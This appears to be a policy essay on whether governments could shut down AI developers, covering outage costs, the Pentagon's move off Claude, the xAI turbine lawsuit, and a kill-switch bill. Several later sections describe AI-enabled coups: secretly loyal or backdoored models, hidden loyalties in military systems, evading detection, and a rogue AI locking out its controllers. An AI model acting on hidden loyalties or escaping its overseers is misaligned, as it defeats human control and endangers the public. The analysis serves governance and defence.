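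Each satellite should supply its computers with 120 kW, slightly less than one rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips can draw. That is enough to run about six copies of the model at 20 kW each. Matching the IT power of Colossus 2 would take about 10,400 satellites. A few copies could therefore run in orbit by the end of the decade, but satellites could replace a large developer's data centres only if SpaceX came reasonably close to its schedule.

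The government would still have ways to stop such a system. Operators control satellites from the ground, so officials could get a court to order the operator's staff to switch the computers off. They could also revoke its licence and stop its launches, which it would need because satellites in low orbit usually have to be replaced after several years. Starcloud is even more exposed because it relies on other companies' rockets. A developer that rented satellites from SpaceX could lose access as easily as any other cloud tenant.

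SpaceX itself would be the hardest company to stop. It develops models through SpaceXAI, launches its own rockets and runs Starlink, whose satellites would exchange data with the new ones by laser. If its managers refused an order, officials would have to take over the control rooms and find engineers willing to send the commands. Shooting the satellites down would be a poor alternative, because the debris could destroy other satellites, including the government's own.

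## Whether a government would be willing to shut a developer down

Officials who can stop an AI developer may still decide not to. The fifth premise of the chokepoint argument is that the people with the authority would use it in time, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. The US government seriously damaged Anthropic after falling out with it. In the same months, it went to court to protect the power supply of SpaceXAI, whose model Grok the military was using in a war.

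### What an outage would cost

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $185 million a day. Its customers would lose more than that each day if the service stopped, because businesses usually pay for a model only if it is worth more to them than its price. How much more is uncertain, and the closest evidence comes from cloud computing.

On October 20, 2025, two automated systems at AWS tried to update the same data at the same time, and many services in its Northern Virginia region could no longer connect to each other. Parametrix's *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025) estimates that US companies lost between $500 million and $650 million. The most severe phase lasted about 2 hours and 36 minutes, and a patchier phase lasted another 7.5 hours, according to Insurance Edge's *Parametrix Estimates AWS Outage Costs* (2025). Averaged over both phases, the loss was $50–64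 million an hour. Parametrix sells insurance against outages, so it has some interest in a high estimate. CyberCube estimated that the outage affected more than 70,000 organisations and caused insurance losses of $38 million to $581 million, according to Actuarial Review.

An AWS region supports far more than AI, so losing one developer for an hour would probably cost less than losing a region for an hour. But a shutdown might last weeks, and a company would find it much harder to make up a month of lost work than a morning.

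Italy is a small example of a government cutting people off from a model. In 2023, its data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) compared the work of more than 36,000 software developers in Italy and other European countries. During the block, experienced programmers in Italy became less productive on routine tasks, but less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code, perhaps because ChatGPT had been giving them errors they couldn't spot. According to the paper, people could easily get round the ban with a VPN, which hides a user's location. Models do much more of programmers' work now, so a similar ban would hurt them more.

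As a rough estimate, suppose a shutdown would cost Anthropic's customers five times what they pay, or about $925 million a day. If a shutdown would certainly prevent a disaster, it is worth ordering when the chance of the disaster multiplied by the damage it would do is greater than the cost of the shutdown.

| Length of shutdown | Cost to customers | Chance that justifies it for a $100 billion disaster | Chance that justifies it for a $1 trillion disaster |
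|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $0.9 billion | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 2 weeks | $13 billion | 13% | 1.3% |
| 3 months | $83 billion | 83% | 8.3% |

If officials weighed the harm from a shutdown equally against the harm it might prevent, a short pause would be easy to justify, but a long closure would make sense only if they were nearly certain of the danger or feared an enormous disaster. Real officials would give more weight to the harm from the shutdown, because everyone would see the outage and know whom to blame, while few people would credit them with preventing a disaster that never happened.

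Officials find it much easier to act after an attack than before one. On September 11, 2001, US aviation officials ordered every civilian aircraft to land within about an hour of the second plane hitting the World Trade Center. Most flights stayed grounded for two days, and Congress later gave the airlines $5 billion in compensation. Officials probably would not have given the same order on September 10 because of an intelligence report.

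### Neighbours, investors and China

If officials cut the power to a shared site instead of getting its owner to suspend the developer, they would also harm the other businesses that use it. At Colossus 2, an outage could affect Grok, which the military says it needs.

Investors are harder to protect. A permanent closure would put most of the $276 billion that Anthropic has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft in doubt. Those three companies are among the largest holdings of ordinary index funds, through which many pension schemes invest, so some of the losses would reach people who don't use chatbots.

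The financial crisis of 2008 suggests how fear of such losses affects officials. U.S. officials let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail on September 15, and a day later, with markets in turmoil, the Federal Reserve lent $85 billion to rescue the insurer AIG. A government might similarly close one AI developer, see the stock market fall, and refuse to close another. A pause of a few days would frighten officials less, because the developer's contracts would survive it.

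Rivalry with China is another reason to hesitate. Axios' *Anthropic ban may threaten the military's AI advantage over China* (2026) described a race measured in "weeks and days" and said that alienating a leading American developer could help China. Closing the developer would presumably help China more.

However, Anthropic accounted for only about a fifth of the computing that the five leading American developers were using at the end of 2025. Most of the machines it uses belong to other companies, which could rent them to its competitors. If the United States shut Anthropic down, it would lose the use of one company's models and disrupt a strong research team, but it would keep the chips. The China argument works better against halting the whole industry because, as Barnett points out, a state that slows down alone risks falling behind.

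### How long the Pentagon took to give up Claude

Before the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, an official conceded that Claude would be difficult to replace quickly. The official told Axios that other companies' models were "just behind" in specialised government uses (*Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026).

President Trump announced the ban on February 27, just before the war with Iran, and gave the Pentagon six months to comply. The military used Claude in the attack on Iran that weekend and kept using it afterwards, according to two sources cited in CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*.

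Part of the difficulty was Maven, Palantir's software for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. It relied on prompts and workflows that engineers had built with Anthropic's coding tool, as Jeans and Stone reported for Reuters. The Pentagon started testing rival models within days, asking 25 "power users" which they preferred, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). But in mid-March its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start the transition (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*). This kind of work is slow, according to Scientific American, because staff have to remove each connection to the old model separately, and the new model needs security approval before it can go on a classified system.

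On May 1, the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies to put their AI on its classified networks (Martin (2026), *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models by September 10, and that the Maven work had moved "months ago". He expected to finish the move by the end of September (Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

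The BBC's sources said the military was still using Claude in early October, including in operations against Iran, according to a summary on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk (吳 (2026), in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*). The Pentagon then confirmed to the BBC that it had stopped. Michael and the BBC's sources could both be right if the last tenth of the work included some operations outside Maven. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the change hadn't hampered operations (Belfiore (2026), in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*), but he had an obvious reason to say so because Palantir's software had to change.

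The Pentagon took about seven months to stop using Anthropic, which it had called a security risk, and it used Claude in a war in the meantime. This is good evidence that a government can come to depend on one model, but weaker evidence that the government would have been afraid to shut the developer down. Closing Anthropic's data centres that spring would not have stopped the Pentagon's own copies of Claude. An agency that used Claude over the internet would have lost it immediately, so its managers would have had more reason to object.

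### The Justice Department and xAI's turbines

In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil-rights organisation, sued SpaceXAI (called xAI in the court papers) over the gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that power Colossus 2. It claimed that the company was running the turbines without the permits that the Clean Air Act requires, and asked the court to stop them until the company had the permits.

In June the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. The department argued that the NAACP was threatening national security by "seeking to shut off the power supply" for AI that supports military operations. Mississippi Free Press (2026) reports that the department relied on a statement from the Pentagon's chief AI officer, and that Mississippi's governor also supported dismissal. According to *Powering Data Centers and the Permitting Problem* (Coleman, 2026), the department said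 Grok was one of only three AI models that could support "mission critical operations", including choosing targets in Iran.

The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue polluters. Coleman, a law professor, explains that the Justice Department normally stops such a suit by showing that the government is already prosecuting the violation. Here it had no plan to prosecute, and argued instead that the executive branch may decide that nobody should enforce the law in a particular case. It relied partly on a 2023 Supreme Court decision that let the government end a private fraud suit, but the fraud statute, unlike the Clean Air Act, expressly allows the government to do that.

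SpaceXAI made the same argument on October 12, when it told an appeals court that the military "relies on Grok for targeting operations" in an ongoing conflict, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026).

On October 19 the trial judge, Debra Brown, let the government join the case but refused to let it end the suit. She wrote that Congress had wanted individuals to be able to sue even when governments decline to enforce the act (Katherine Lin (2026), in *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*). Four days later the government asked her to declare that the suit couldn't proceed over its objection (Bot Mutiny (2026), in *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines*). On October 30 Brown rejected the company's request for dismissal, ruling that turbines on trailers don't count as exempt "mobile sources"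 (Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). Her rulings let the case continue but don't require the company to turn off any turbines.

The department's claims about Grok are legal advocacy and probably overstate how much the military needs it, since if three models could do the work, the military would still have two without Grok. But the case shows how supplying the military can benefit a company, because officials then have their own reasons to keep its power on. The officials were also helping Anthropic, which had begun renting part of Colossus 2 only weeks after the Pentagon blacklisted the company.

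The case also shows that the president's officials don't have sole control over a developer's power supply. If the NAACP wins, a judge could order the turbines shut down against the government's wishes, although the reason would be air pollution rather than anything the AI had done.

### Evidence that officials would act

The Trump administration was much less protective of Anthropic. The supply-chain designation threatened billions of dollars of the company's revenue. Fortune (2026) called it "unprecedented", and Reuters reported that an appeals court has upheld it. In June the Commerce Department also got Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

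Fear of harming a leading developer clearly didn't stop these officials, but neither measure was nearly as damaging as a full shutdown would be. The June order covered only two models, so customers could turn to Anthropic's other models or to another company's. In the same year, the administration also defended a developer that was helping it fight a war, while punishing the one that had refused its terms. If that pattern continues, the fifth premise probably holds for a company that has quarrelled with the government, but it is much less certain for one that has made itself useful.

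Public opinion might push officials towards restraining AI development. Klaassen and Frazier cite a Politico poll from September 2026, taken after a summer of incidents involving rogue AI. Six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause in development.

People who want to pause development may still want to keep the models they already use. Barnett argues that restrictions would be politically easier if they let people keep using existing models. A government could do this by stopping a developer's training runs without shutting down its service. That would be a sensible response to fears about the next model, but in a conflict with the company itself, it would leave the company with its income, users and current models.

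### Company influence on politics

AI companies have the money to resist government restraint, and Barnett expects them to lobby against it, partly because their leaders tend to believe in the benefits of advanced AI and stand to gain enormously from it. They could also use their own models for persuasion. Barnett cites one case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site devoted to discrediting critics.

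Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict AI regulation, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. But another AI developer, Anthropic, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

The industry's campaign spending achieved little in the November 2026 midterm elections. According to the newsletter Transformer, the industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well, although AI didn't seem to decide many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. The new Congress could create a shutdown power or hold hearings on why nobody had used one, but the executive branch would still have to give the order.

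Company influence could also deepen society's dependence on AI, which Barnett considers harder to reverse than the influence itself.

### Could a shutdown become unthinkable?

Dependence on AI will probably keep growing. Businesses are redesigning their work around models, and investors are paying for data centres because they expect demand to rise. If this continues, a day without AI could eventually be as disruptive as a day without electricity, and officials would not want to cause one.

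That is a strong argument against switching off all AI, but a weaker one against switching off a single company. During 2026, for example, the Pentagon put more AI on its classified networks even as it stopped using Anthropic's. Vincent quotes Michael as saying that, regardless of what happened with Anthropic, it was a mistake to have been "solely reliant on one model". Michael wanted several suppliers because the leader changes so often. A department with several suppliers can lose one with much less trouble.

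Other developers might also be able to serve the lost customers. At the end of 2025, the other four leading American developers would have needed about 24% more computing to replace all of Anthropic's. They would add that much in a little over two months if their computing grew as fast as the world's AI computing has been growing. It would take less time if Amazon and Google rented them the machines Anthropic had been using, or if the four developers didn't need to replace the computing Anthropic used for research.

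Even with enough capacity, switching models takes time. According to Scientific American, staff who have spent months with one model know how it tends to fail, and they have to learn this again with its replacement. A company that buys through a cloud platform offering several models might switch in days, while one that has built its software around a single model could take as long as the Pentagon did. Governments could shorten the delay by requiring hospitals, banks and other essential services to keep a second supplier ready.

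Having several AI suppliers helps customers only if the suppliers don't all fail together. Anthropic and OpenAI both rent computing from Microsoft and CoreWeave, so closing a shared site could stop a customer's main model and its backup at once. If the danger came from something all the leading models shared, officials would have to stop every supplier, and customers would have none to switch to.

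## Whether the argument holds against a developer seeking power

A developer could survive a shutdown if it already had power that didn't depend on its own data centres. The chokepoint argument's sixth premise is that the developer has too little of this power to matter, so stopping its models ends the conflict. That is a fairly safe assumption about a company that simply refuses an order, but a much less safe one about a company that has spent years gaining influence, put its models inside the armed forces or made an ally of the president.

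### How AI could help a small group seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought study, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine in detail how company leaders, officials or a head of state could use AI to take over a country. They consider future AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, hacking and similar work, and argue that it would help plotters in three ways.

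A developer seeking power with AI would need fewer people. Even a dictator relies on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to help. AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview from August 2025, mentions a military government in Ghana that gave up power because so much of society opposed it. A ruler whose soldiers and officials were AI systems, all loyal to one person, could ignore that kind of opposition.

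A developer could also build secret loyalties into its models. In the study's example, a chief executive has replaced the company's researchers with obedient AI systems and tells them to make the next model secretly loyal. That model passes the loyalty on to its successors, and eventually one of them designs military robots. Anthropic researchers have built a crude version of a hidden agenda by training a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. In April 2025, Davidson told the podcast 80,000 Hours that existing models weren't clever enough to carry out a sophisticated plan of this kind undetected, but models have improved a great deal since then.

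The third way is to keep the best AI for a few people. Davidson suggested that 1% of a leading developer's computing could one day do the work of a million talented people plotting full time. If a developer had a million chips, 1% of them would handle only about 31,000 tasks at once. Handling a million tasks at once would take 32 times as many chips, or about three years of growth at the recent worldwide rate.

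A shutdown would quickly end the advantage of exclusive access, because a million AI strategists are useless once the chips are off. It would not stop secretly loyal models that already run on the government's machines. And if the AI is loyal to the president, the president would have to order the shutdown despite benefiting from the AI.

Plotters may not have to defeat the whole army. Davidson relies on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers in a coup mostly want to be on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and famous buildings to make their victory look certain. Davidson thinks a coup could succeed with 10% of an automated army if the other 90% did nothing. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, though very few were in mature democracies.

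Davidson put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at roughly 10%, a number he called "very made up". He justified it by imagining two uncertain steps with a 40% chance each, which gives 16%, not 10%. He then wondered whether the risk should be higher still, because a company and a president are separate threats.

Davidson expects that a government could use its "default monopoly on force" to gain a lot of control over how companies' AI is used, if it tried. Aschenbrenner makes a similar point, that the government has the biggest guns. Davidson doesn't find this entirely reassuring, because a president who took control of the best AI could use it for a coup.

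### Five kinds of developer

The table lists five positions a developer might be in and, for each, the premise of the chokepoint argument most likely to fail.

| The developer's position | Premise most likely to fail | What might still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| It openly refuses a lawful order | None, if officials act quickly | Account suspensions, arrests, police in the buildings |
| It gains influence by legal means | Officials can lawfully order a shutdown (3) | Antitrust, lobbying and disclosure laws |
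| Its models, with hidden loyalties, run military systems | Its power depends on its own running models (6) | Off-switches in the weapons, rival suppliers |
| It is allied with the head of government | Officials would use their authority in time (5) | Courts, Congress, elections |
| It has its own energy, robots or foreign bases | The state can physically stop its sites (2) | Military force, sanctions, a host government |

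### Open refusal and quiet influence

A developer that openly refuses a lawful order is in the weakest position. Officials know from the refusal when to act and, if the order came from a court, have grounds to jail the managers for contempt. If the developer rents its machines, the cloud operators can suspend its account within hours, and if it owns them, police can enter the buildings. Some copies of its models may survive elsewhere, but not enough to support the business.

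Even here the sixth premise doesn't fully hold. The developer could have used its models beforehand to find flaws in the government's software, and a few people with laptops could exploit those flaws after the data centres had closed. But such an attack would make a deal with the government almost impossible. A company that wanted power would do better not to refuse openly until it expected to win.

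A developer seeking power might never need a coup. In an interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar warned that a small elite could gradually gain control of the world's main political and economic decisions without one. The developer could give politicians useful advice, fund their campaigns and bring jobs to their districts, all of which can be legal.

This would take little computing. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Davidson for 80,000 Hours, imagined the equivalent of ten people working out how to win over each member of Congress. For all 535 members, that means 5,350 AI agents. At 50 tasks for every 16 chips, they would need about 1,700 chips, less than 0.2% of a million chips.

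How well it would work is less clear. A University of Zurich experiment surprised Davidson. In it, AI posted arguments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and as he remembered it, the AI was more persuasive than almost all the human commenters. But he doubts that AI's power to persuade will be unlimited, because people tend to trust sources they have known for years. Turning influence into permanent control of the United States by legal means would also take a long time, because amending the Constitution requires two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states.

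A government watching this happen would know where the company's data centres were and could easily shut them down, but it would have no lawful reason to. The sixth premise would also fail, since cutting the power wouldn't remove the company's money or its friendships in Congress. Antitrust cases, limits on campaign spending and lobbying disclosure rules are better suited to the problem. They take years, so they have to start well before the company looks dangerous.

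### Hidden loyalties in the armed forces

Cutting the power to a developer's data centres would leave the military's weapons working, because they don't run on the developer's electricity. If the developer had hidden a loyalty to itself in the AI that controlled those weapons, the shutdown might even trigger the hidden behaviour. The sixth premise fails completely in this case, because the developer's military power would come from the state's own weapons.

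Armed forces have long had weapons that, under defined conditions, can choose and attack targets without a person approving every shot. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), gives the Phalanx gun, the Aegis ship-defence system and the Patriot missile system as examples. None of them could occupy a capital city, so this danger depends on armed forces replacing many more soldiers with machines. ARI wants the military to certify autonomous weapons before awarding contracts, so that commanders and Congress know when the weapons are likely to fail. Certification would probably catch ordinary faults more reliably than something a developer had deliberately hidden.

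The developer would have serious difficulties too. In the AXRP interview, Davidson noted that a hidden loyalty has to pass tests that nobody has invented yet. If someone kept a copy of the weights, a new test could expose the developer five years later. Training records could also reveal the loyalty. A general-purpose model probably wouldn't control drones directly, so it would have to plant the loyalty in hundreds of specialised systems while contractors, and officials worried about Chinese sabotage, checked its work. Davidson thinks this "might just turn out not to be doable".

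Forethought suggests giving autonomous weapons a remote off-switch that people control and that works even if the AI misbehaves. It also recommends buying from several suppliers. Davidson's example is a robot that one company's model controls and another company's model can shut down. If each supplier had a 5% chance of having hidden a loyalty in its model, and the two were independent, the chance that both had done so would be 0.25%. The Pentagon's agreements with seven AI companies could offer this kind of protection. But the protection largely disappears if the suppliers all used the same AI to design their systems, because that AI's developer could then have compromised all of them.

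The off-switch could also help someone seize power. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a president hacks the military's robots, disables some and uses the rest to impose martial law. Anyone who controlled an off-switch for the whole army could do this without hacking.

### A president on the company's side

A president who wants to protect a developer can decline to give the order. The fifth premise then fails, and it no longer matters how quickly officials could have stopped the machines.

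Such an alliance could be powerful because each side has something the other lacks. Davidson says political legitimacy, money and the work of superhuman AI complement each other. Wiblin suggested that a president might let a friendly company build what amounted to a private army and not enforce weapons laws against it. The company could say it was only making general-purpose robots.

A president would also need less secrecy than a company. As commander-in-chief, he could openly demand that military AI obey his orders, and Davidson thinks he could make a plausible legal case for doing so. *Law-Following AI*, a legal article, warns that government AI agents might become "AI henchmen" that carry out unlawful orders human officials would refuse.

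Judges could still resist, as one did in Mississippi when she refused to let the Justice Department end the lawsuit over SpaceXAI's turbines. But judges depend on the executive branch to enforce their orders, because federal marshals work for the Justice Department. Congress can cut off money or impeach the president, but both take time and many votes.

An election might replace the developer's ally with a hostile successor. That possibility is somewhat reassuring, but it also gives the developer a strong reason to keep its ally in office.

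### A company with its own energy, robots or bases

In another of Forethought's scenarios, a company's AI automates its own research and then most other work. The company raises trillions of dollars and builds factories full of robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to make small drones and attack military and government leaders.

Davidson thinks as few as 10,000 drones might be enough to seize important sites and intimidate important people. Making that many isn't difficult, since Ukraine produced roughly two million in 2024, or about 10,000 every two days. Arming them secretly and coordinating them without thousands of human pilots would be harder. The rest of the armed forces would also still exist afterwards, so the plan would depend on their deciding not to fight.

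The second premise fails here in its usual form, because police can't walk into a building defended by armed robots. A state could still attack the company's data centres and power plants from the air, and the Gulf attacks showed that a few strikes can keep a data centre offline for months. But the state would then be fighting a small civil war rather than simply switching a company off.

No AI developer is close to this position at the end of 2026. SpaceX has gone furthest in owning its energy, rockets and communications, but it depends on many human employees. Davidson also knows of no weapons manufacturer that has staged a coup with its own products. He attributes this partly to soldiers operating the weapons and partly to armies buying from several companies. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers to operate them, and the dominance of one AI developer could leave armies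 with a single supplier.

The best historical example of a company with foreign bases is the East India Company, which ruled much of India and for a time had about twice as many soldiers as the British army. Parliament took away its territories and troops in 1858, after a rebellion in India. The company's army didn't save it, partly because its directors, shareholders and charter were all in Britain. An AI developer could avoid that weakness by moving its leaders abroad as well as its machines, but it would then be under the power of whichever government took them in.

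### Arrests, frozen accounts and seized buildings

A defender of the chokepoint argument could reply that the state doesn't need a perfect way to cut off power and computing, because it can also arrest the developer's leaders, freeze its money and take over its sites. On this view, a company that expects all this won't try to seize power.

Arresting one person can change a company's behaviour quickly. French police arrested Pavel Durov, the chief executive of the messaging service Telegram, in August 2024. A month later, Telegram said it would give the authorities the phone numbers and internet addresses of users who broke its rules, if it received a valid legal request. The arrest, which didn't require seizing any servers, was probably a major reason for the change.

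Russia went much further against the oil company Yukos, even though the company controlled a large share of the country's oil. Its chief executive, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, was the richest man in Russia and gave money to opposition parties. Police arrested him in October 2003, and prosecutors froze a large block of the company's shares. In December 2004 the state auctioned off Yukos's main production business to collect disputed taxes, and a state-owned rival soon acquired it.

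Freezing an AI developer's money would work well if the developer rents its machines, because a cloud operator has little reason to keep serving a customer that can't pay. But the freeze would usually take weeks to work, and an operator that had invested in the developer might let it pay later.

Nationalisation would go furthest. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former technical employee of a leading AI developer, imagines it happening in stages. The government first demands access to a model, then demands changes to its training and finally control of the company. Along the way it can reassign chips and buildings, take data and code, offer loans with conditions, replace the board, put pressure on foreign staff through their visas, or write regulations that favour more cooperative rivals. The essay estimates that another developer with the skills to run an existing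 data centre could be using it within weeks.

jhallard expects nationalisation to ruin what the government wanted. The best researchers have plenty of money and other job offers, so they leave. Investors lose confidence and customers follow, until the government controls a company that is no longer among the leaders. This is a good argument against nationalising a developer to get its technology. It is a much weaker one when the government only wants to remove a threat, since a company that has lost its researchers and customers is no longer very dangerous.

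Automation complicates this defence because it would make plotters easier for the state to stop once it knew about them, but harder to detect. jhallard points out that as AI takes over research, power inside a developer will move from hundreds of researchers to a few executives, and governments are good at putting pressure on executives. But a company with few human employees also has few people who could notice a plot, refuse to take part or call the police.

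### Would the threat of punishment be enough?

How well the threat deters a company depends on how likely a takeover attempt is to succeed. Suppose the company's leaders value taking over the country at nine times what they would lose if they failed. On a simple calculation, trying is worthwhile if the chance of success is more than 10%, because at 10% the expected gain (0.1 × 9) equals the expected loss (0.9 × 1). To deter them, the state has to keep the chance below 10%. Severe punishments for failure may not help much if the leaders expect to win.

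Most executives would need far better odds than this, or would never consider trying to seize power, because they are already rich and have a great deal to lose, including their freedom. Davidson thinks many of them may be unwilling to secretly make a model loyal to themselves. Forethought adds that many people who might seize power would do so only if they got an easy chance. Modest obstacles could therefore prevent many attempts, even if a determined plotter could get round them.

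Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, suggested another deterrent. An executive who succeeds in giving a model a secret loyalty has shown that models can hide their goals, so they should worry that the model is pursuing goals of its own. Davidson accepted that this might make some people hesitate, but he expects companies to deploy powerful models widely despite such worries, and doubts that adding a loyalty would make them much more cautious.

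Deterrence also depends on whether the state notices the attempt and how it responds. Filan and Davidson mentioned Yevgeny Prigozhin, whose company, Wagner, supplied Russia with mercenaries. Prigozhin spent months publicly insulting Russia's military leaders, but the government tolerated him while his troops were fighting in Ukraine. In June 2023 he turned his troops against those leaders. They took over a military headquarters in Rostov and came within about 200 kilometres of Moscow in a day, before Prigozhin agreed to stop. He died in a plane crash two months later. The state could have arrested him beforehand but didn't, and the near-certainty of punishment didn't deter him.

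An AI developer's preparations to take power could be harder to detect than tank movements. New factories and large purchases of weapons parts leave evidence, but a chief executive who uses 1% of the company's chips for private planning may not. Forethought recommends that developers tell outsiders what their best models can do and how they use their computing, record what employees ask the models to do, and protect whistleblowers.

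The study also suggests taking a digital fingerprint of each model, a short string of characters calculated from its weights. Even a tiny change to the weights produces a different fingerprint. Comparing fingerprints would show whether someone had altered the model after training. It wouldn't reveal a loyalty the model had from the start, so auditors would also need access to the training data and the code.

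Once officials know about a plot, they should usually be able to act faster than the developer. Suspending its accounts takes hours, while Davidson estimates that converting an industrial base to making weapons would take a few months. The state loses this advantage if the developer has already made AI systems secretly loyal to it or can immediately attack through computer networks. Very fast progress in AI would also reduce the advantage. Deterrence therefore depends mostly on detecting plots, and a ready-made power to cut off a data centre doesn't make them easier to detect.

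### A shutdown power in the wrong hands

A government that can easily shut down AI developers has power over the companies and everyone who uses their models. A president could threaten to close a developer unless it removed a safeguard, gave a friend a contract or stopped serving a political opponent. The threat might never become public, because a company that gave in would have no reason to go to court. Russia's treatment of Yukos shows how effectively a state can deal with a powerful company and how a ruler might use that ability.

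The June 2026 order against Anthropic made this worry more concrete. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for using it. *The Captured Exception*, by harmoniousdiscourse, stresses that the government needed only a one-page letter and no prior hearing. The same administration had blacklisted Anthropic three months earlier. The order may have been justified, but customers could not tell whether the main reason was safety or the earlier quarrel.

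A president could also use a shutdown to prepare a coup. Shutting down every developer except a loyal one would create exclusive access, one of the three dangers Forethought identifies.

The AI Kill Switch Act could also reach individual users. Under the U.S. House draft, once an incident has occurred, the homeland security secretary could order a developer to suspend a particular account that the secretary considered likely to break the law or the developer's terms of service. Only the company could appeal, so a newspaper or campaign that lost its account would have to rely on the company or find another legal route.

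Critics also object that a switch is a security risk. An opinion article in CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, describes the proposal as another attempt by Congress to require a backdoor, "a deliberately engineered vulnerability" that attackers will try to exploit. The Washington Examiner op-ed *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes a stronger claim in its headline and opens with a scenario in which a rogue AI attacks air traffic control and changes the passwords on its own servers.

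How serious the risk is depends on the switch's design. Under the House draft, the developer would keep the switch, much as it does now, so "backdoor" better describes a switch inside every chip, or one that officials could operate remotely, than this bill. But whoever kept it, a single command that stops every copy of a popular model would tempt a foreign government or a blackmailer. The switch also needs separate credentials, and preferably separate equipment, because one that relies on the same passwords as the servers would fail in an emergency like the one in the op-ed, where the controllers are locked out.

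### How many people should have to agree?

According to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful*, if too few people control a shutdown power, they can use it as a political or commercial weapon, but if too many have to agree, it may be useless in an emergency.

Some simple arithmetic shows how large this trade-off can be. Suppose that each official has a 1% chance of supporting a wrongful shutdown in a given crisis, and a 5% chance of being unavailable or refusing when a shutdown is necessary. If they decide independently, the results are:

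| Who must agree | Chance that a wrongful order succeeds | Chance that a necessary order fails |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 1% | 5% |
| Both of two | 0.01% | 10% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 14% |

Requiring any two of three officials to agree is better in both respects than relying on one. But the calculation assumes that the officials are independent, and they are not if the same president can dismiss all three. The House draft would require the secretary to consult two officials, but the president can dismiss both and neither would have to agree, so in practice the president would control the switch.

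A judge would be a more independent second key. An order could take effect immediately and lapse unless a judge approved it within a few days, which would address the usual objection that courts are slow. Similarly, American surveillance law already lets the attorney general authorise surveillance immediately in an emergency, but requires an application to a special court within seven days. The House draft instead leaves it to the company to go to court.

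Supporters of the bill can fairly reply that the present situation is worse. Lieu argues that officials in June had to improvise with a trade rule not designed for AI emergencies, and that they had no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. The bill directs the secretary to consider milder measures when writing its rules, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving users to an earlier version. It also requires a report to Congress after each order, though it sets no deadline. These provisions improve on a private letter, but they don't stop a president from using the older laws as well.

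Narrower triggers would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but the bill's triggers already don't cover a company that uses an obedient model to plan a coup. Adding "seeking power" to the list would be a poor fix, because a hostile official could apply it to ordinary lobbying. Criminal law is safer, since investigators normally have to show a judge some evidence before they search a building.

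That approach already requires more than one branch of government to agree, but it is much less useful against a company allied with the president, because federal prosecutors work for him. State prosecutors don't work for the president, and he can't pardon state crimes, so a state where a developer has offices or data centres could bring its own case, though the federal government might oppose it.
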